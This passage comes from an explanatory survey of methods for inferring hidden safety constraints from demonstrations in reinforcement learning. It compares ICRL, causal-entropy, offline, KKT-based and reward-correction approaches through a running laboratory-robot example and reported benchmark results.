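Researchers usually judge the resulting policy by its feasible reward, which is the reward it earns before its first violation, and its violation rate, which is the share of episodes (complete runs) that contain a violation. Neither score is enough alone. For example, a robot that never moves can have a violation rate of zero without doing its task.

Papers define the violation rate differently. Anwar et al. and Baert et al. both end an episode at the first violation when they measure reward, but they count violations per time step. Counting per episode can give a much higher rate. A robot that spends 3 of its 60 steps in the corridor on every trip violates the rule in 5% of steps and 100% of episodes.

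Anwar and colleagues tested three environments in which an agent earns more reward by breaking the rule. In LapGridWorld, an agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters a tile with a dollar sign. An agent with no constraint steps back and forth on one such tile and earns more than the demonstrator does by driving properly. The other two environments are HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated walking robot with a state of 113 numbers. In both, the agent earns reward for covering distance in either direction and can move backwards more easily, but the hidden rule forbids going more than 3 units behind the starting line. The learner received one demonstration of 200 steps for LapGridWorld, 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each for HalfCheetah, and 45 of 500 steps each for Ant.

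Two simpler methods served as baselines. One trains an ordinary classifier to tell the demonstrator's trajectories from those of an agent with no constraint, then uses the classifier as the constraint. The other adapts GAIL, an imitation learning method, by adding $\log \zeta(s,a)$ to the nominal reward, so that forbidden actions receive a very low reward. Over 5 random seeds in LapGridWorld and 10 in the other two environments, both the full method and the GAIL version matched the demonstrator, while the classifier did much worse.

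Anwar and colleagues then transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots: an Ant with two of its four legs disabled, and a point robot rewarded for circling its starting position at a distance of 10 units, which would take it into the forbidden area. Only the full method's constraint let these robots perform as well as an expert. With the constraints from the GAIL version and the classifier, the robots never broke the rule but earned less reward than a robot that ignored it, probably because those constraints banned far too much.

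The GAIL version looked as good as the full method until the task changed, so matching the demonstrator on the original task is weak evidence that a learner has learned the constraint. Baert and colleagues repeated the transfer tests with 10 seeds and also found that Anwar and colleagues' method clearly beat the GAIL version.

Two things made the transfer to the point robot easier. A point robot has no joints, so Anwar and colleagues retrained the network on Ant's position alone. This in effect built in the fact that the rule depends on position, which is a large part of what the network has to learn. The rule was also a single straight boundary.

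### When outcomes are partly luck

The likelihood above assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Suppose the laboratory also has a goods lift. If the lift is waiting, which happens one time in ten, the trip to the freezer by lift has length 2. Otherwise it has length 10. The average is 9.2, so sensible staff take the middle route, which has length 6.

The original formula weights each possible trip by its reward, including the lucky ones, so it treats luck as something the staff can choose. The lift gets a weight of $0.1 \times e^{-2} + 0.9 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.0136$, against $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ for the middle route. Under this formula, staff choosing between the two would take the lift about 85% of the time. Since they never use it, banning the lift would gain 1.87 nats per trip, far above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1. The robot would infer a constraint that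 doesn't exist, when the staff are only avoiding a gamble.

McPherson and colleagues avoid this by using causal entropy, which scores an action by its average outcome:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The sum includes only the actions the constraint allows. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting sensibly, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The lift now has a value of −9.2, and the model predicts that people will take it about 4% of the time. Banning the lift gains only 0.04 nats, so the robot doesn't ban it.

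The algorithm also estimates how much risk the demonstrators accept by setting each limit on the chance of entering a state as low as the demonstrations permit. But it still requires a finite list of states.

Baert and colleagues combine causal entropy with neural networks, so their method can handle both random outcomes and continuous states. On a small grid, they raised the probability that a move would go to a random neighbouring cell. As the randomness grew, their method lost a little reward and committed slightly more violations, while two methods built on the original formula, including that of Anwar and colleagues, deteriorated.

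The method is sensitive to how much weight it gives to entropy. A simulated swimming robot broke the rule in 0.2% of time steps with a weight of 0.0001, but in 33% with a weight of 0.00001. A robot balancing a pendulum broke it in at least 11% of time steps at all four weights that Baert and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that the learned policies fall short of the demonstrators in many tests.

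### Learning from records alone

Without a good simulator, the robot has to run this loop in the building, where its first policy goes straight down the corridor. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) removes the need for practice by learning from stored data. Its method, ICSDICE, uses the data to estimate what behaviour with more reward than the demonstrator's would look like, and infers the constraint from that. The constraint is still inferred from shortcuts the demonstrator declined, but the shortcuts come from stored data instead of a simulator or a known model of the robot.

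However, the records have to contain the shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that ICSDICE needs a second set of data from policies that may have broken the rule. For the simulated robots they tested, they used 200,000 recorded steps from such policies and 50,000 from the demonstrators. In the laboratory example, an earlier robot would have had to drive past the experiment. Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints accurately and outperformed other methods. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own method, ICSDICE's policies broke the hidden rule in an average of about 82 to 170 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the robot.

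### Putting safety into the action values

Papadopoulos and Vouros object to scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps. A single unfamiliar step can make an otherwise safe trajectory look forbidden, and the product can become tiny even when every step looks fine (1,000 steps scoring 0.99 each give about 0.00004). They also worry about the opposite mistake, where a large reward can lead the policy through states whose safety is uncertain.

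Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't infer a constraint at all. It trains a network to estimate the probability $d(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and uses this to mix the task reward with a safety penalty:

$$R(s,a) = d(s)\, r(s,a) + (1 - d(s)) \log d(s)$$

In a familiar state with $d = 0.9$, the robot gets 90% of the task reward and a penalty of 0.01. In an unfamiliar state with $d = 0.1$, it gets 10% of the reward and a penalty of 2.07. The action value $Q(s,a)$, the total the robot can expect after taking an action, therefore reflects both the task and safety. SafeQIL also pushes down the values of actions in unfamiliar states when they exceed the value of a similar demonstrated state. The robot can still learn to return to familiar states after a mistake, because the actions that lead there have higher values.

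Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks, such as driving to a goal around hazards. They ran every method with three random seeds. The table gives the average reward per episode, then the average safety cost. ICRL is the method of Anwar and colleagues, at whichever of two settings had the lower safety cost. VICRL is a variant that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. The unconstrained agent uses SAC, the reinforcement learning algorithm that SafeQIL builds on.

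| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | VICRL | GAIL imitation | Unconstrained | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.3 / 34 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 27.1 / 29 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | −3.8 / 70 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | −0.6 / 57 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

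SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task, and a lower cost than ICRL. But it never came close to the human's cost of zero, and its reward was negative on two of the four tasks. On the goal task, its reward was 81% lower than the unconstrained agent's and its cost was 30% lower. On the circle task, where the rule is a simple boundary, VICRL was the safest method and matched the human's reward. On the goal task, VICRL was about as unsafe as unconstrained PPO, the algorithm it builds on.

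When Papadopoulos and Vouros raised the number of demonstrations on the goal and push tasks from 40 to as many as 320, nearly every method performed worse. They suspect that the demonstrator solved the same layouts differently on different days, which gave the methods conflicting examples.

SafeQIL also has no separate rule that could be reused for another robot or task. Its penalty depends on whether a state looks like the demonstrations, so the laboratory robot would avoid the long route as well as the corridor. On the microscope run, it would have to treat any floor the staff hadn't used as potentially unsafe.

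## Can constraints be learned without anyone, or any robot, breaking them?

The training loop in the last section runs policies that enter forbidden places, and ICSDICE, the offline method of Quan and colleagues, needs records from policies that may have done so. Neither is acceptable when one trip through a forbidden place could ruin an experiment. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues only calculates the shortcuts, so nobody has to drive them, but it needs a model of how the robot moves, an exactly known objective, and demonstrators whose routes are close to the best of all available routes.

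Optimal control can also be used to infer constraints from safe behaviour alone, based on where a demonstrator came right up to a boundary and stopped.

### Pull and push

Suppose staff park a trolley along a wall. They want it as close as possible to a door 10 metres along, so their reward is $-(x-10)^2$, where $x$ is the trolley's position in metres. But they always stop at 7 metres, because the wheels would shake an experiment if the trolley went any farther. The slope of the reward there is $-2(7-10) = 6$, so pushing the trolley 1 centimetre farther would gain about 0.06. Competent staff would do so unless something prevented them, so a robot watching them can conclude that the limit is at 7 metres. If they had stopped at 10 metres, the slope would have been 0, and the robot could tell only that any limit is at 10 metres or beyond.

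The general version uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a constrained optimum of a smooth problem normally has to satisfy. Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, and write the unknown rule as $g(\tau, \theta) \leq 0$, where $\theta$ stands for whatever the learner has to find, such as the position of a limit. The equation $h(\tau) = 0$ describes how the robot moves. If no small change to $\tau$ would improve it without breaking a rule, there are multipliers $\lambda$ and $\nu$ such that

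$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stationarity:} \quad & \nabla R(\tau) = \lambda\, \nabla g(\tau, \theta) + \nu\, \nabla h(\tau) \\
\text{feasibility:} \quad & g(\tau, \theta) \leq 0, \quad h(\tau) = 0, \quad \lambda \geq 0 \\
\text{complementary slackness:} \quad & \lambda\, g(\tau, \theta) = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Stationarity means that, at the demonstrated solution, the gradient of the reward equals the sum of the constraint gradients, each weighted by its multiplier $\lambda$. Complementary slackness means that a multiplier can be nonzero only if the demonstration is at that constraint's limit. For the trolley, $g = x - \theta$ and there is no motion to model. Stationarity gives $\lambda = 6$, and since this isn't 0, complementary slackness requires $x = \theta$, so $\theta = 7$. Ordinary planning solves for $x$ given $\theta$, whereas here the learner observes $x$ and solves for $\theta$ and $\lambda$.

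The multiplier is again the rate at which reward would rise if the limit were relaxed, here 6 units per metre. Its size doesn't affect the inferred limit, because a multiplier of 0.1 would put the limit in exactly the same place. In Scobee and Sastry's method, by contrast, a small forgone reward is weak evidence of a constraint.

In two or three dimensions, the push also has a direction. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, use this direction to let one robot learn about an obstacle from another robot's swerve while the two carry furniture together. Each robot has a safety filter, a program that changes the planned action as little as possible to keep the robot clear of obstacles. For a round obstacle and simple dynamics, the difference between the planned and actual action points directly away from the obstacle's centre. If the radius is known, one observation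 made while the filter is intervening is enough to locate the centre. The filter also limits how quickly a robot may use up its remaining clearance, so it can intervene before the robot reaches the obstacle. The observer has to know the planned action, which is a reasonable assumption for two robots with the same planner but harder to meet when a robot is watching a technician.

### When the shape of the rule is known

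*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) studies constraints with straight boundaries. Given the number of boundaries and the times when the demonstrator touches each one, a learner can find them exactly by solving linear equations. This information is rarely available, so the paper's method searches for the boundary and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. It adds boundaries one at a time until the fit stops improving much. The search for each boundary always converges, though not necessarily to the true boundary.

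Obstacles add a complication. Being outside a rectangular box on the floor means being beyond at least one of its four sides, and the learner doesn't know which side mattered to the demonstrator. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, represent each such choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1. This turns the KKT conditions into a mixed-integer program, which standard solvers can handle. Complementary slackness is also a choice, since either the multiplier is 0 or the demonstrator is touching the boundary. For the trolley, with $M$ as some very large number, it becomes

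$$\lambda \leq M z_1, \qquad \theta - x \leq M z_2, \qquad z_1 + z_2 \leq 1, \qquad z_1, z_2 \in \{0, 1\}$$

The multiplier of 6 forces $z_1 = 1$, so $z_2 = 0$ and the limit cannot be beyond 7. Feasibility rules out anything nearer.

Many values of $\theta$ often satisfy all the conditions. Chou and colleagues call a point safe only if every one of these values allows it, and unsafe only if every one forbids it. For each point, they check whether any of these values allows it, as the 2018 method did for grid cells, and whether any forbids it. If values of both kinds exist, the point is marked "unsure". The true $\theta$ is always among these values, so the safe and unsafe labels are always correct, and a robot that plans only through the area marked safe cannot break the rule.

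The proof assumes that the learner has the right family of shapes and that each demonstration is exactly locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve it. For less careful demonstrators, Chou and colleagues minimise the total mismatch with the KKT conditions, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the guarantee holds, it may cover very little. In one of their examples, a wall with no thickness would have explained the demonstrations as well as the real obstacle, so the learner couldn't be certain that an area of any size was blocked.

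The objective need not be fully known either, because its weights can also be treated as unknowns. Whether the constraint can be recovered depends on the range of behaviour those weights allow. Chou and colleagues recovered a box exactly with 20 unknown weights that all penalised long paths. They recovered nothing with only two unknown weights that could also be negative, because the demonstrators might then have been trying to maximise path length.

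In a harder test, a robot arm with seven joints had to serve drinks. A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, and the program had to find 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar, how far the glass could tilt and how close the arm could come to a customer. It took 17.2 seconds and recovered the safe and unsafe regions completely, although the person's movements were not optimal. The earlier sampling method never learned that the bar top and the cabinet were obstacles. For a simulated quadrotor, the program had to find 23 numbers from six flights. No single box could fit the flights, so the program added a second, correctly matching the two buildings.

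Not all real constraints are made of boxes, so in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) fit a more flexible statistical model, a Gaussian process. They fit it to the points where demonstrators touched the constraint boundary and to the boundary's direction at those points, then use the model's uncertainty to choose which demonstration to ask for next.

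### Rules between several agents

When two trolleys must stay 2 metres apart, each driver's best path depends on the other's. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) assumes that the drivers have reached a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by slightly changing their own path while the other's stayed the same. Each driver then has their own KKT conditions, and the learner looks for rules that satisfy all of them together. The guarantee about safe and unsafe areas also applies here, under the same assumptions.

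Solving for round collision zones took 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with 100. When Zhang and colleagues applied the 2020 single-agent method to three simulated quadcopters, it treated two of them as moving obstacles and failed to recover the rule. They also tried a method that treats collision avoidance as a penalty in each agent's objective. Across 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals, the penalty method's plans broke the true rule 36% of the time, while plans based on the inferred constraint never did. These simulations favoured the constraint method because the demonstrations came from solving the same kind of KKT conditions that it inverts. Demonstrations from wheeled robots were less perfect and the recovered boxes were less accurate, but a planner that stayed within the area marked safe still avoided collisions.

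Zhang and colleagues also prove that some rules cannot be learned from any number of demonstrations. Suppose a second rule requires the trolleys to stay 1 metre apart. Drivers who keep 2 metres apart to follow the first rule never get close enough to break the second, so their demonstrations cannot reveal it. Failing to learn the second rule does no harm until someone relaxes the first.

### Imagining the violations

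The methods of Chou and colleagues and their successors need equations for how the robot moves. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Counterfactual KKT, which instead trains a network $\hat f(s,a)$ on the steps in the safe demonstrations to predict the next state.

If the shape of the rule is known, the mixed-integer program can use this network in place of the equations. Zhang and colleagues tried this with one demonstration per robot, on HalfCheetah and Ant, neither of which may go behind position −3. The program put the limit at −2.98 for HalfCheetah and at −2.05 for Ant, where it was nearly a unit too strict. They link the error to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less well. A version of ICSDICE with the same shape of rule gave −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant, which would let Ant go almost a unit into the forbidden region.

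If the shape is unknown, a second network $\hat g(s,a)$ represents the rule, with positive scores for forbidden steps. Its first loss looks only at what the demonstrators did. With $s'$ as the state that followed each step, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}} &= \underset{\text{demonstrated steps}}{\text{average}} \left[ \|\nabla \hat L\|^2 + 10 \max(\hat g, 0)^2 + 0.01\, (\lambda \hat g)^2 + 0.1\, |\hat g| \right] \\
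\hat L &= -r(s,a) + \lambda\, \hat g(s,a) + \nu \cdot \big(\hat f(s,a) - s'\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term measures the imbalance between pull and push, and the second penalises forbidding anything the demonstrators did. The third is complementary slackness. The last keeps scores near 0, where the boundary lies, because the network might otherwise give every demonstrated step a comfortably safe score.

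This loss treats each step separately, although the true KKT conditions link each step to the next. When Zhang and colleagues trained on whole trajectories instead, the calculation failed for two robots, and the reward fell sharply for the others.

The second loss covers places the demonstrators never went. The program takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, adds random noise to the actions and uses $\hat f$ to predict where they would lead. It does this 64 times for each stretch and scores each imagined run by

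$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{23} \gamma^h\, r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^{24}\, \hat V(s_{24})$$

Here $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come, so a run can't score well just by collecting reward early and ending in a state with little reward left. The program keeps each run that scores higher than the demonstrator's actions do in the same model. It then trains $\hat g$ until its average value along each kept run exceeds a set margin.

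The kept runs are again shortcuts that the demonstrator declined, but here the robot imagines them using a model it learned from safe data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the motion model and the estimate of future reward are exact, every kept run must break a rule. If a run broke no rule, the demonstrator could have followed it and done better. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the kept runs against the hidden rules of five simulated robots. For every robot, at least 92% of the kept runs contained a violation.

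A run that breaks a rule also contains steps that don't. On HalfCheetah, none of the kept runs broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last. The loss raises the scores of the harmless early steps too, which could create false constraints.

Each loss makes up for a weakness in the other. Trained on imagined runs alone, the network ranked states by risk well but marked every step in the stored test data as forbidden. Trained with the KKT loss alone, it was too permissive on four of the five robots.

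### How safe the results were

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area that Counterfactual KKT inferred had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE scored 0.43, although it also had data that could contain violations. Zhang and colleagues marked the riskiest 15% of each map as forbidden regardless of the scores, so this comparison tests how well each method ranks places more than how well it finds the boundary. A planner using the rules learned by Counterfactual KKT broke the true ones in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even a planner with the true map broke them in up to 6% of time steps, because its controller cut across corners.

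On the simulated robots, the average number of violations per 1,000 steps was:

| Robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Limit on position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT was safer every time, but even 2.8 violations in 1,000 steps would be too many in the laboratory. The policies had also learned partly from unsafe data. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the stored data that ICSDICE relies on, after removing the steps that the inferred constraint forbade. The constraint came only from safe demonstrations. The maze planner did not need the stored data.

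The motion model is a likely source of error, because it has seen only safe steps and the imagined runs lead away from them. Extending the runs from 24 to 48 steps raised average violations on all five robots, from 54 to 80 on HalfCheetah, though results varied widely between random seeds. For rules of known shape, Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change in the model's weights, from $\hat\psi$ to $\psi$, moves the recovered limit by a roughly proportional amount at most:

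$$\|\theta(\psi) - \theta(\hat\psi)\| \leq K\, \|\psi - \hat\psi\| + \text{terms of second order}$$

The constant $K$ depends on the problem and may be large. The result also requires smooth functions and a well-behaved solution, and it doesn't cover the version that uses a network to represent the rule.

The slope of the reward also has to be right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations on HalfCheetah rose to 133.5 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match both the values and the slopes reduced violations to 51.1, but this requires knowing the true slopes.

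### Where the balance misleads

The KKT conditions work poorly for rewards that arrive all at once. If the robot earns 1 point on delivery and nothing before, the reward's slope is 0 almost everywhere and can't be used to infer constraints there.

They also assume that the demonstrator stops exactly at the limit. Suppose one technician parks the trolley at 6.8 metres and another at 7.1. No limit satisfies the conditions for both, because it must be at least 7.1 to allow the second technician, and the first then stopped at least 30 centimetres short of it. Chou and colleagues' relaxed version would choose 7.1. The robot will then sometimes park too close to the experiment if the true limit is 7, or avoid 40 centimetres of harmless floor if it is 7.5.

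Local optimality is easier for human demonstrators to achieve than global optimality. Staff who always pass a pillar on the left, although passing on the right is slightly shorter, may still be taking the best path on the left. A method that compares whole routes would infer that something forbids passing on the right, but the KKT conditions don't support that inference.

For the same reason, they miss the laboratory's corridor. Walls separate it from the middle route, so no small bend in the route leads into it, and the route is locally optimal whether or not the corridor is off limits. The trips to the freezer therefore give no evidence of a ban. Counterfactual KKT might still find one, since an imagined run that starts near the junction could turn into the corridor. But the robot would evaluate that run with a motion model and an estimate of future reward learned entirely from trips that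 went the other way.

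## Why not simply learn a reward that dislikes the forbidden thing?

Most of the methods described so far keep the inferred rule separate from the reward. A simpler approach is to learn a reward correction, a term added to the nominal reward so that the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal. In the laboratory, any penalty above 2 for entering the corridor explains the staff's detour, so no rule is needed.

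Without a nominal reward, even more reward functions would fit the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere can explain the behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. A penalty that explains the freezer trips can still be too small for another task, as 2.5 was on the microscope run, and it can also fail on the freezer trip itself.

Suppose the robot learns a penalty of 3 for driving past the experiment. On ordinary trips it takes the middle route, as the staff do. Then someone needs a sample in the freezer urgently, and the task reward subtracts 3 for each unit of length. The total penalty is now 3 × 4 + 3 = 15 for the short route and 3 × 6 = 18 for the middle route, so the robot drives past the experiment. It will do so whenever the task reward subtracts more than 1.5 per unit of length, because saving 2 units then outweighs the penalty of 3. A hard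 constraint would have ruled out the short route, and the robot would have taken the middle one.

The staff might use the corridor on an urgent day too. Their trips show that they won't enter it to save 2, and both the penalty and the rule are guesses about what they would do to save 6. If one trip can ruin the experiment, it is safer to guess that they would still stay out.

### The case for learning a reward

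The three-level optimisation behind ICRL is slow and unstable. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one of the levels is unnecessary. They start from this form of the problem:

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \Big[ J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \Big]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ when following $\pi$. The learner's policy $\pi$ is chosen to outscore the demonstrator's on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The cost function $c$ and the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ are chosen to make the demonstrator's score as high as possible relative to the learner's.

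The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. Now suppose that the class of cost functions is closed under positive scaling, so that if it contains $c$, it also contains $3c$ and every other positive multiple. Any pair $(c, \lambda)$ then gives the same result as the single cost function $\lambda c$ with a multiplier of 1. The multiplier can go, which leaves

$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi}\; \Big[ J(\pi_E,\, r - c) - J(\pi,\, r - c) \Big]$$

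This is ordinary IRL, with $-c$ as the reward correction. In the laboratory, a corridor cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3 becomes a corridor cost of 3.

The network of Anwar and colleagues doesn't meet the condition. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the cost of a step can't exceed 1 and a separate multiplier has to scale it. Hugessen and colleagues use a network whose output can grow. Their proof covers how well the learner accounts for the demonstrations in the environment where they took place, but not what happens when the learner applies the result to another task.

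They tested the idea on five simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker, Swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the hidden rules limited the robot's position along one axis. The simplest version, IRL-Base, clips each step's cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. IRL-Plus replaces the clipping with a penalty on costs along the demonstrators' steps. It also uses separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost network so that it can adapt as the learned cost changes.

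The baselines were existing implementations of Anwar and colleagues' ICRL method and of the GAIL version described earlier. Each method ran with five random seeds. Hugessen and colleagues measured feasible reward and the share of episodes with a violation, then compared the methods across all five robots using four summary statistics, such as the mean and the median.

IRL-Base had a significantly lower violation rate than ICRL on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was usually higher too, though not always significantly. IRL-Plus beat ICRL significantly on all four statistics for feasible reward and on three for violations. Most of IRL-Plus's improvement over IRL-Base came from replacing the clipping. Separate networks and resets did little on their own, but helped slightly in combination.

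Earlier work found ICRL more robust than IRL when some demonstrations break the rule. Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on HalfCheetah, with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. The GAIL version earned no feasible reward. IRL-Plus and ICRL both kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus earned more reward than ICRL, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations contained violations.

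These results are good evidence that the extra level isn't needed, but they don't show that IRL is the better method. Results varied widely between seeds, and on two of the five robots the methods' confidence intervals overlapped for both measures. The methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC for IRL and PPO for ICRL, which could explain some of the gap. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt ICRL with SAC, it performed poorly, and no setting they tried worked consistently across the robots. On the other hand, they tuned only one setting of their own method for each robot, whereas earlier ICRL methods had many settings that differed between environments.

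A follow-up from the same group, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, used small driving robots in a simulated town. The known reward was for speed, and the learner had to infer from demonstrations that it should stay in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two loops, the learned correction nearly doubled the time spent in the lane compared with rewarding speed alone, but the robot still left the lane. A hand-designed reward kept the robot in its lane more of the time, but the robot hardly moved, apparently because the penalty for leaving the lane was too large relative to the reward for progress. A reward that trades speed against lane-keeping needs the right penalty, and the learned correction's was too small. The policy with the learned correction also completed a few turns on a real robot.

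### When the rewards or the surroundings change

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that corrections are easier to learn. They consider a learner that can pick any state and action, see where the action leads and see what the demonstrator would do there. For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they compare how many such samples are enough to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$:

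$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reward correction:} \quad & \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2} \\
\text{constraint:} \quad & \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^6\, \varepsilon^2}
\end{aligned}
$$

Both expressions leave out logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. $\sigma$ depends on the sizes of the rewards and costs, and grows when some alternative action is only slightly better or worse than the demonstrator's.

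The constraint bound is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to having to determine whether each action the demonstrator didn't take would have earned more, since only the higher-earning actions must be forbidden. A reward correction only has to make the demonstrator's actions the best ones. Both bounds are upper limits on the samples needed with one simple sampling method, so they don't prove that inferring a constraint always takes more data.

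The saving has a price when the learner moves to a new environment. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with a grid two cells wide and five long. The agent starts at one end of the left-hand column and earns 10 for reaching the other end. The middle cell of that column is forbidden, so the demonstrator sidesteps into the right-hand column, which takes two extra moves. With a discount factor of 0.7, a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell is enough to explain this. At the cell just before it, the two choices have these values:

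$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{straight on:} \quad & -3 + 0.7 \times 7 = 1.9 \\
\text{sidestep:} \quad & 0 + 0.7 \times 3.43 = 2.401
\end{aligned}
$$

In the new environment, the goal is worth 20, and four cells have become slippery, so that moves from them sometimes go astray. The forbidden cell and the correction are the same as before:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{straight on:} \quad & -3 + 0.7 \times 14 = 6.8 \\
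\text{sidestep:} \quad & 0 + 0.7 \times 5.78 = 4.046
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent now goes straight through the forbidden cell. Without the slippery cells, doubling the reward would have been enough, since the sidestep would then be worth only 4.8. The urgent freezer trip had the same result, but there the change was a higher penalty for distance instead of a larger reward.

Their theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Let $Q$ be the value of an action under the corrected reward in the original environment, and $Q'$ its value after the move. If $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $a_C$ the forbidden one, the agent prefers the forbidden action when

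$$Q(s,a_E) - Q(s,a_C) \;<\; \big[Q'(s,a_C) - Q(s,a_C)\big] - \big[Q'(s,a_E) - Q(s,a_E)\big]$$

The left side is the margin by which the correction kept the agent safe, here 0.501. The right side is how much more the forbidden action gains from the move than the demonstrator's action does, here 4.9 − 1.645 = 3.255. To be chosen, the forbidden action must also overtake the other permitted actions. The inequality only rearranges $Q'(s,a_C) > Q'(s,a_E)$, but Yue and colleagues use it to separate three causes of the change: new rewards, new dynamics and a new best policy. The theorem doesn't imply that every correction fails. In this example, a correction of −10 would still have worked after the move.

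A hard constraint sets the cost limit at 0, so any positive cost rules out an action, however much reward it would earn. Yue and colleagues prove that an accurately inferred cost function keeps the agent away from every action that breaks the rule and offers extra reward in both environments. The guarantee doesn't cover forbidden actions that offered no extra reward in the original environment. For example, if a second experiment stood beside the long route, the freezer trips would give the robot no reason to put a cost there.

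Safety alone is also easy to achieve by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. Yue and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about reward, under stronger assumptions. The resulting policy is close to the best one that obeys the true rule if that rule is the same in both environments, the dynamics are similar, and the inferred cost explains the demonstrations well under the new reward.

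They compared the two approaches on four 7-by-7 grids. The goal was worth 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 or 15 afterwards, depending on the grid, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Corrections were quicker to learn, but led to violations on all four grids after these changes. The inferred constraints kept the agent safe and brought its reward close to the expert's. A further test on the first grid used a soft constraint and changed only the reward. The learned correction kept the agent safe when the goal was worth up to 1.4 times as much as before, but failed at 1.6 times. The inferred cost kept it safe up to 2 times, the highest value tested.

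Yue and colleagues also tried HalfCheetah, where the rule forbids going behind position −3. In the new environment they raised the rewards by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction again led to violations, and the inferred constraint did better. This evidence is weaker because they used three seeds, changed the rewards and the observations at once, and took the correction from IRL-Base rather than the stronger IRL-Plus.

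Watching demonstrators in several environments helps with part of the problem. Earlier work showed that learned rewards can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which dynamics to request them in. But this addresses changes in how the environment works, and the urgent trip changes what the task is worth. Also, if the staff would never enter the corridor, no finite penalty is correct, and watching them on urgent days would only raise the minimum penalty from 2 to 6.

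### When no price is right

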